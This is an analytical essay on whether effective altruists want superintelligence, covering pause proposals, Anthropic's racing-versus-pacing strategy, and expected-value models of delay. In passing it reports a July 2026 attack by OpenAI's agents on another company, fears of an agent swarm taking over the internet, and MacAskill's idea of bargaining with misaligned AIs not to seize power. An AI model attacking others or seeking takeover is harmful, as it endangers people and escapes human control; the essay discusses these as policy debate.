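In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the EA donor Jaan Tallinn helped found, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably. In the 2026 article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, describes the supporters as AI pioneers, Nobel laureates, policymakers, faith leaders and public figures. Effective altruists were only part of this much wider coalition, so we can infer little from the signatures about what most effective altruists think.

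The conditions closely resemble Ord's two requirements of safety and legitimacy, and they are much stricter than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Some effective altruists have done more than sign statements. In the same month, Greg Colbourn, who had founded a hotel in Blackpool where effective altruists could live cheaply while they worked, announced a "Pause House" in the town.

Some people inside AI companies also advocate restraint. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the EA funder Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. In it, he treats holding back AI capabilities as one of three things that developing advanced AI safely depends on, along with progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risks. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

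A person can support any of these proposals and still accept reading 1, that superintelligence would be good to have eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly accept it, and their "great tragedy" remark comes close to reading 2. Ord is more guarded. He said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that artificial beings might be humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could fulfil its potential, but that creating successors with very little value would be a catastrophe. He wanted future generations to make that choice deliberately. He doesn't say that humanity needs superintelligence, so he isn't committed to reading 2.

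None of them can hold reading 3, that humanity should build superintelligence soon even at a high risk of disaster. Ord objects to a risk of 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky and Soares would give up all the near-term benefits. Reading 4 is even further from their views, since they think superintelligence would not justify the deaths of the people now alive. A critic can fairly say that some of them want superintelligence very much, but people who want it for its benefits have good reason to wait if they expect that rushing would destroy those benefits.

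Some supporters of a ban may reject even reading 1. The 2025 statement doesn't say that superintelligence would be desirable once the statement's conditions were met, and someone who expects scientists and the public never to agree could sign it as a permanent ban.

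## Effective altruists who would build it under conditions

Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which is trying to build superintelligence, though he thinks a wiser world would not let any company build it yet. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his almost seven years at the EA funder, on a team that investigated four hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He left to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave.

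Many people in and around effective altruism hold some version of this position between stopping and racing. The usual argument for it has four steps.

1. Somebody will probably build superintelligence, whatever careful people do.
2. Careful developers at the frontier can do safety research, set norms for the industry and influence the law.
3. They can do this only if their models compete with the best.
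4. So careful people should help build those models.

A person can accept all four steps and still wish there were no race, so working at an AI company is poor evidence that someone wants superintelligent AI.

### Why safety advocates did not fight the labs

In a 2022 essay, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Scott Alexander wrote that it was odd for people who feared advanced AI to be on friendly terms with the people building it. He compared this to environmentalists and oil companies thinking of themselves as one "fossil fuel community". His explanation was largely strategic. He shared the worry Grace reported, that they would mainly slow down the most careful companies, and he thought that if safety advocates attacked the labs, they would lose their influence inside them.

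*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes two plans that lay behind this strategy. "Plan A" is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, during which people work on alignment or find ways to make the pause permanent. "Plan C" applies if nobody can get a global pause. Under it, the most safety-minded companies try to stay ahead of the rest, then stop at the last moment and use their lead to do alignment research before releasing a superintelligence they hope is aligned. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan for that situation.

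Alexander says that until about 2023, the AI safety community thought Plan A had little chance and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, the community put more effort into Plan A. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all started before that change. His account supports part of Gebru's history, because people who feared superintelligence did spend those years preparing for careful developers to build it. But they did so because they thought nobody could stop it, and Alexander says they would always have preferred a pause.

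### Whether somebody else would build it

Carlsmith relies heavily on the first step. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he doesn't think medical or economic benefits could justify such a risk at present. He thinks a company's only defense for trying to build it is that a rival might do so otherwise. He adds that people can easily abuse this excuse, for example when they mainly want to be involved.

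The argument depends on what would happen if the careful developers stopped. If their rivals are racing mainly because the careful companies are, then those companies are part of the reason "somebody will build it anyway." Carlsmith considers this objection in a footnote and grants that the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by holding back together. But he replies that some developers say they will charge ahead regardless of what anyone else does, and a careful company can't influence them by setting an example. This is a good reply about those developers, but it is less convincing about the investors, engineers and governments who might treat the race differently if a leading company left it.

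Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation shapes which uses of a technology make money. Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so also has a duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances.

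Soares's standard is demanding, and Carlsmith only partly meets it. Carlsmith supports using coordination and enforcement to make sure nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, but he says this isn't the current focus of his work. One EA Forum reader thought Carlsmith could do more good as a diplomat or lobbyist for an international treaty, and said his post read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" by someone who had concluded the opposite. Other readers mostly disagreed with that comment.

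### What a careful company can do

Holden Karnofsky spent several years working out what a careful AI lab could achieve. In a 2023 essay on how AI companies could help, he recommended alignment research, strong security and common safety standards. He also advised companies to avoid hype and acceleration, and to set up their governance so they could one day put humanity's interests ahead of profit.

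Carlsmith's list is similar. He says a frontier company can study its most capable models and publish the results, show people examples of frightening behaviour, argue for regulation or pauses, switch to using AI for alignment research at the right time, and start "freaking out at the right time and in the right way". He is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things at a crippling cost to its business.

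Dario Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for the process by which a careful company improves the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruiting. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

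In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei reports that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. He is describing his own success, but the sequence is at least what we would expect from a race to the top.

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing SB 53, a California AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version. Anthropic's later draft of a federal bill disappointed many safety advocates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft also left out Amodei's ideas about slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable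 and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying these ideas were so new that staff were still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Even a more ambitious proposal may not persuade anyone, since Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

Some of this work doesn't require a frontier model. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, wrote that exposing worrying incidents and helping the public understand them could easily be the most effective way to build support for safety standards. Outside investigators can do that, such as the evaluators at METR, who investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on another company.

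Amodei's own case for slowing down also weakens the claim that safety researchers need the newest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If so, researchers already have plenty to study. Alexander would answer that the most useful research will be on systems just short of superintelligence, which don't exist yet.

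That leaves influence, which is harder to get from outside an AI company. Rivals may copy a competitor more readily than a critic, and legislators may trust a company's warning when it goes against the company's own interests. But a company loses some of this influence if too many of its potential critics work there. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously and says he is "biting the bullet" by adding to the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic. His presence could also make outsiders trust the company more than they should. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* had noticed that many newcomers to AI safety viewed Anthropic favourably by default because of its association with EA.

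### Whether taking part speeds up the race

The biggest drawback of the careful-developer plan is that one more strong competitor may make everyone go faster. Amodei admits that while the race to the top works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

Suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, and that a careful company's participation brings superintelligence forward by six months. Taking part then raises the risk by two points, so it is worthwhile only if the company's research, example and lobbying lower the risk by more than that. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Carlsmith judges Anthropic "net positive in expectation", which is a guess that the benefits are larger than the added risk. He feels worse about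 the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison would have to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that he is less sure of the answer than he would like to be.

Anthropic once seemed more reluctant to lead. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying on an earlier podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations were. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed not to push the frontier. He also thinks Anthropic took costly steps to hold back, and that giving up a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise.

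Mowshowitz reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, of things Anthropic did in the past year that look like racing. The company had set up a team to design its own chips and made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. In a comment on the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei replied that the chips, computing deals and AI development work were ordinary business and began before he called for a slowdown. He conceded that the company could have handled the comment better. In a footnote to his November essay, he says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

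The most thorough recent critique of the strategy is *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing "to the most capable AI it thinks it can control". CA23 thinks it would then pause to spend its lead on alignment research, and finally let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive action that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23 relies on what the company does rather than what Amodei says, but ordinary commercial ambition would produce much the same behaviour.

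CA23 also makes a fair case for the strategy. Lasting safety from existential risk is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few plans for it that anyone has laid out in full. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the plan might be the best available. Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary use, commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and competitors have probably improved some of their safety practices because of Anthropic. CA23 adds that present-day humans are "not that moral", which could give the company a reason to gather power. Shyam Sankar accuses effective altruists of believing this sort of thing, and it would alarm many people who like the other points.

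CA23's first objection is that Anthropic probably won't have much of a lead, perhaps less than a month. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If both are right, a careful company can get the time it needs only by persuading or forcing its competitors to slow down too. The online post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* similarly says that racing to automate AI research doesn't seem to make sense unless the company expects a real lead, which seems unlikely when everyone else is racing in the same direction.

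Vitalik Buterin, one of the donors on Weiss-Blatt's list, objects that Plan C is hard to tell apart from plain racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with an openly nationalistic call to build powerful AI first and finds that the two "amount to basically the exact same thing", since in each the good people accelerate so that they have room to do good before the bad people catch up. Buterin is right that the plans require the same things of a company day to day, but they differ in whether the company will stop near the end, which outsiders can't check until it is nearly too late.

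### Stopping alone

In his essay, Alexander argues against SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters think safety-minded companies should stop even if others carry on, and that their employees should quit and warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did. Alexander fears that this would ruin the chances of Plan C and do little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and he thinks resignations with public warnings obviously work. But he also notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, so their practical differences are smaller than they look. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice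 is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. His second is for the most careful companies to arrange one among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), proposes that one frontier company stop its capability research on terms it chooses and move the staff to alignment and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training. Irving thinks this is better than either stopping for good or carrying on.

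A pause by one company would directly test the claim that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. If competitors also paused, the claim would look much weaker. If they didn't, the company would have lost little except time. Irving expects the hard part to be deciding whether the pause has worked, because competitors' responses would be ambiguous and companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence. A company with a lead of under a month might also lose it during even a short pause.

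### MacAskill on stagnation and living with superintelligence

William MacAskill has argued that going without new technology is also dangerous. In *What We Owe the Future*, he worried that civilisation could stagnate at a level where people can make terrible weapons, such as engineered viruses, but lack good defences against them. The longer it stayed there, the more likely a catastrophe would become. He also thought advanced AI might rescue a civilisation whose shrinking population left it with fewer researchers.

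This is a reason to accept something like reading 2, even for someone who doesn't hope for a digital utopia. But it gives little support to reading 3, because MacAskill was writing about technological progress in general stalling for a very long time, and a moratorium on superintelligence would leave people free to develop vaccines and better protective equipment.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They expected this to bring new weapons, chances for small groups to seize power and hard questions about the rights of AIs. They argued that the "tempting plan" AlgorithmWatch quoted, aligning superintelligence and letting it solve everything else, isn't enough, because people will have to make some of the important decisions before such an AI can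 help.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill urges the movement to take on the mission of making the transition to a world with AGI go well, including by working on neglected subjects such as the welfare of AIs and the risk of coups. He concedes that his main arguments may seem very weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since almost nothing else would matter to them. Much of the disagreement between MacAskill and Eliezer Yudkowsky comes from their different estimates of how likely a takeover is.

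In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill also discussed proposals for living alongside AIs whose goals differ from ours. One is to make the AIs averse to risk. Suppose an AI has an even chance of taking over a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars, and values each extra dollar as much as the last. People would have to offer it about $500 trillion not to try. A risk-averse AI would accept far less for certain, just as comfortable citizens of rich democracies rarely rebel. The proposal only works if the AI believes that people will keep the deal and that the offer isn't another test. MacAskill restricts the idea to fairly early systems, since an AI certain of winning would have no reason to make a deal.

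MacAskill would rather have several democracies build superintelligence together than leave it to the United States alone, because any one democracy might turn authoritarian and several are unlikely to do so at once. He says that many people who worry about existential risk favour "quite intense concentration of power" because they think fewer developers means fewer chances for disaster. MacAskill disagrees, but his remark is better evidence for the "few careful hands" accusation than most of what its supporters cite.

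### Amodei's pacing proposals

Amodei distances himself from effective altruism, so his views are better evidence of where some of its associates have ended up than of what its members want. In June 2026 he complained that politics moved too slowly for AI, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. By September he also wanted AI development to slow down.

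His first essay on "pacing", *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building better AI, so it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. And the attack by OpenAI's agents made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

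Amodei wants companies to keep building AI but to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the weak models of the day was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In November he outlined legislation with risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI improves itself. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

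He still calls a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Amodei and Carlsmith both work for Anthropic but justify its work differently. Carlsmith thinks no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best options he sees are getting lucky or getting weaker AIs to solve the problem in time. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Soares reports that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

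Some outsiders doubt that Amodei means to slow down. Scientific American reports that Anthropic had proposed a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties, and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead." The LessWrong writer rahulxyz points out that after the companies endorsed pacing, they released models that beat their previous records. These releases are consistent with Amodei's proposal, which allows progress that "will still seem fast", but they show that endorsing pacing commits a company to little before governments set limits. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the man proposing the rules runs the leading company.

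### When they would stop

These writers would stop or wait in different circumstances.

| Writer | Would stop or wait | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | For a global pause; failing that, for as long as the careful companies' lead lasts | Whether those companies will have a lead, or will spend it |
| Carlsmith | Until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely, if everyone can be held to it; Anthropic might also have to drop out alone | What would show that the time had come |
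| Karnofsky | When a model gains a dangerous ability before the protections against it are ready | Whether companies will keep to this without a law |
| Amodei | If he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely | What evidence would change his mind |
| MacAskill | He proposes safeguards, such as risk-averse AIs and control by several democracies | Whether a failure of the safeguards should halt development |

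Karnofsky's condition comes from his work on "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to delay development or deployment if it can't put the necessary protections in place in time. He wrote in 2023 that he would have the world pause if it were up to him, though he was less sure about a pause covering only some developers.

Anyone who sincerely holds one of these stopping conditions rejects reading 4, because they accept that some dangers would outweigh building superintelligence. Carlsmith also rejects reading 3. He thinks humanity should wait, and that even a completely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence came a few years later. But he believes humanity will eventually need advanced AI, "or something equivalently capable", to realise anything near its full potential, which is close to the premise reading 2 requires. A critic can also fairly reply that someone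 who helps a company build superintelligence at a double-digit risk is contributing to what reading 3 recommends, whatever they think humanity should do.

It is much less certain that the companies would honour such conditions. According to Calvin's list, the third version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the company's written commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. His assurance that "we would stop" now depends on the judgment of people who have a great deal to lose by stopping.

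Some evidence suggests that Anthropic will make sacrifices. Amodei cites its delay in releasing the Mythos model, its strict biological safeguards and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, although he thinks outside considerations forced the company to make several of them. Leaving the race would be a larger sacrifice than any of these.

Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out at the right moment, "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary". To try to protect his own judgment, he has arranged his finances so that he could afford to quit and could afford for Anthropic's shares to lose their value. A reader of his LessWrong post asked why he was taking shares at all, arguing that someone whose job includes assessing Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding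 it unsafe.

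## The case for speed, and whether expected-value reasoning supports it

Matthew Barnett, a self-described effective altruist who disagrees with most of the movement about AI, wants the technology to arrive sooner. He says that when he co-founded an AI startup, a prominent member of the movement called him a "sellout and traitor" on X.

Barnett and his opponents often argue about expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Whether this method favours speed or delay depends largely on whose lives are counted and how much safer a delay would make the technology.

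### Barnett's arguments

Barnett first argues that delaying advanced AI would harm people who are alive now. He expects the technology to speed up medicine, perhaps enough to cure ageing, so a delay would mean that more people die before the cures arrive. He says many supporters of a pause have told him it could be worthwhile even if it caused billions of people to die early. This suggests to Barnett that they care less about those people than about future humans who may never exist.

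His second argument is that advanced AIs will probably be conscious and share many human moral concepts, even if nobody manages to align them, and that it is arbitrary to prefer human values to theirs. Barnett would consider human extinction a tragedy, but he thinks a valuable civilisation could still spread through the universe if AIs replaced humanity. He therefore rejects the idea that even the smallest reduction in the risk of extinction justifies enormous sacrifices by the living.

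He is also less worried about the danger than most of the movement. He expects unaligned AIs to get jobs, own property and campaign for legal rights, because trading with people would serve them better than trying to overthrow governments. He takes the good behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence that alignment may be fairly easy, since people could use each aligned model to help align a slightly smarter one. He also thinks that governments usually regulate new technologies too much, and that campaigners for stricter AI rules would therefore probably make matters worse.

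One reader on the EA Forum replied that researchers had already tried supervising a strong model through a chain of weaker ones, and that this had helped with chess puzzles but not with the kind of training used for ChatGPT. The reader also named synthetic biology as a technology that governments regulate too little. Barnett's optimism about GPT-4 looks less justified now that OpenAI's agents have attacked another company, in July 2026.

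Another reader complained that Barnett switches between a reasonable claim, that AI's benefits to living people outweigh its risks, and a monstrous one, that human extinction might be fine if AIs were happier. Barnett denied believing the second claim, but his two arguments do rest on different moral views. The first is based on what matters for people who exist now, and the second on all the value the universe might ever hold. Someone who holds the latter view has almost no reason to hurry.

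### The total view

The total view counts the wellbeing of people who do not yet exist, so any delay seems disastrous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about ten trillion stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each one. On those figures, every second of delay in settling those stars would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

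Bostrom concluded that longtermists should not seek the fastest possible technological progress, although the earlier part of his argument, read alone, could suggest that they should. He argued that whether humanity reaches the stars at all matters far more than how soon, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically delay technology by only years or decades.

If the future could last a billion years and its value is proportional to its length, a delay of *d* years loses *d*/10⁹ of that value. If humanity will probably survive anyway, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about a hundredth of the value, so it is worth a delay of up to ten million years. If humanity's chance of survival is only 50 per cent, the same cut is a bigger proportional gain, worth a delay of nearly 20 million years.

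A ten-year moratorium would lose one part in a hundred million of the future's value. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would make up for that loss. Bostrom summed up his advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!", and the movement seems to have understood him. According to the EA Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, writers who use that phrase to argue for longtermism typically mean the value lost by never expanding into space, or by doing it badly, rather than by doing it late.

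So the total view favours safety over speed whenever a delay makes success more likely, even after allowing for the chance that another catastrophe comes first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that chance against the danger of launching advanced AI. In this kind of model, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. For example, if other risks total 0.1 per cent a year and a launch today would have an 80 per cent chance of success, a year's delay must raise that chance by more than 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile.

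Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". A total utilitarian can therefore accept some risk from AI, but mainly to escape other risks, since getting the benefits sooner counts for almost nothing.

Barnett's second argument does little to weaken the case for delay. If a civilisation of unaligned AIs would be worth 99 per cent as much as one that people built with aligned AIs, a takeover would lose only a hundredth of the future's value. Reducing the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 100,000 years instead of ten million, which is still far longer than anyone proposes to wait. The total view would favour haste only if the unaligned AIs' civilisation were at least about as valuable as the alternative, and believing that is close to successionism. Barnett's case for speed must therefore rest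 mainly on the benefits to people alive today.

### The person-affecting view

On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for particular people, usually those who already exist. Extinction is bad on this view because it kills them, not because it prevents others from being born. Bostrom called a similar premise loaded in 2002. A year later, he wrote that a utilitarian who accepts such a view would have to weigh people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

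Some invented numbers illustrate how different the result can be. Suppose that successful superintelligence would give each living person 1,000 more years on average, while never building it would leave them 40. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, the gamble breaks even when

(1 − *x*) × 1,000 = 40,

which makes *x* 96 per cent. At any lower risk, building it increases the average number of years people have left.

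But that compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and people could also wait a while. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk of killing everybody and would give people an average of 800 more years. If they wait a year, 0.75 per cent of them die first, so the wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4 per cent. Counting the value of the extra year itself would lower that threshold to about 0.5 points.

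On the total view, by contrast, cutting the risk by less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point would justify a year's delay. So people who agree on every fact about AI can disagree about how fast to build it because they disagree about whose welfare counts.

Still, 0.6 points is a small reduction to expect from a year's research on a technology with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk would fall to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two. People who cared only about those now alive would wait about ten years, until the risk was around 7 per cent. Delay is harmful on this person-affecting view, but haste is better only when the risk is already fairly low or waiting does little to reduce it.

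### Bostrom's model

Bostrom examines the person-affecting view in far more detail in his 2026 paper. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery" for an otherwise fatal disease, which represents human mortality, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. A person who kept that death rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent.

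That threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to 33 per cent. It also depends on who gets the treatment, and some of the paper's readers thought it might be only the rich. In the 1,000-year illustration, if one person in ten got the extra years and the rest lived as before, the average would be 136 years and the threshold about 71 per cent.

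Bostrom then allows people to delay the launch while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. These are some of the best waiting times in the simplest version of his model:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
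| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense when the starting risk is high and safety research reduces it steadily but slowly. If research is very productive, a short wait is enough. If it achieves almost nothing, people die while they wait and get little in return.

The eight-month delay in the table and the ten-year wait in the illustration are for the same case, a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. They differ mainly because of the death rate. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so for people to have 40 years left on average, that chance has to be 2.5 per cent, more than three times the real rate of about 0.75 per cent. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a delay of a few years, and the model greatly overstates how many of them would die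 during it. Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually short is therefore weaker than it looks, although the real death rate would still favour an immediate launch in some cases, such as a starting risk of 5 per cent that falls by a tenth each year.

Bostrom also argues that people should usually wait longer if they care less about years in the distant future, and somewhat longer if they are reluctant to risk the years they already have for a chance of many more. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward.

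### The pause he recommends

Bostrom recommends a late, short pause, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He divides development into the time before anyone has a system ready to launch and the time after. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. In his scenarios, this research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve, after which progress slows. The best pause therefore usually begins when the system is ready and lasts between a few months and a few years.

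The "swift" part matters for the accusation against effective altruists. Bostrom finds that decision-makers who can also shorten the first stage often should. In one scenario, the system is five years away, an immediate launch would carry a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until the system exists. In the model, the best plan is to get the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, when the risk would be about 26 per cent. If developers had kept to the original schedule and paused for just as long, it would have been about 20 per cent. The best plan therefore adds six percentage points of extinction risk to get superintelligence five years sooner, though the exaggerated death rate contributes to this result.

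Bostrom acknowledges that the paper leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. He also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

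### What living people want

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, some readers thought it misrepresented even the people it was supposed to be about. Jan Kulveit objected that people want things other than more years of good life, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Kulveit also expected others to quote the paper as if it showed that acceleration was desirable in general.

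Something like this happened within days, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark (2026) did mention that a pause might make sense at the very end, but the headline omits the condition that only people alive today count.

Bostrom told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or claim to endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth studying separately. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but parts of the paper are worded less carefully. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only if future people don't matter.

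Habryka also argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Few people would want their ancestors to have taken that bet, but in Bostrom's simplest model a chance of just over 3 per cent would have been enough to justify it.

Another reader defended the assumption, arguing that people are having fewer children and that politics is nearly all about the interests of the living. The reader also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is decent evidence that most people are not longtermists, but they only have to care a little about future generations for the result to change. A third reader reran the simplest version of the model, assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life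 expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

The same reader raised a more disturbing problem. In the choice between launching now and never launching, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certainty that 97 per cent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call those certain deaths mass murder. Bostrom answered that the calculation is only about life expectancy and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that people may object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies are fair, but in making them Bostrom concedes that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to justify the gamble.

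Others asked why the choice should be between superintelligence and death, when people could put more effort into ordinary research on ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress there would be a good reason to wait longer. If people could expect to live for centuries anyway, they would lose much less by letting safety research continue. His paper includes versions of the model in which death rates fall before the launch, but one reader complained that he never estimates how likely this is.

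### Who may take the gamble

Unlike a patient considering surgery, people can't opt out of the launch of a superintelligence, and calculating average life expectancy doesn't settle who is entitled to go ahead with one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this matters a great deal. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines taking a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, but any sane passenger would refuse because there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone in the car would die.

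Häggström compares this with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a powerful new model. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also puts eight billion lives at risk rather than the four in the taxi. Everyone in the taxi knows the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI. The passengers were also asked whether they accepted the risk, unlike the people AI would endanger.

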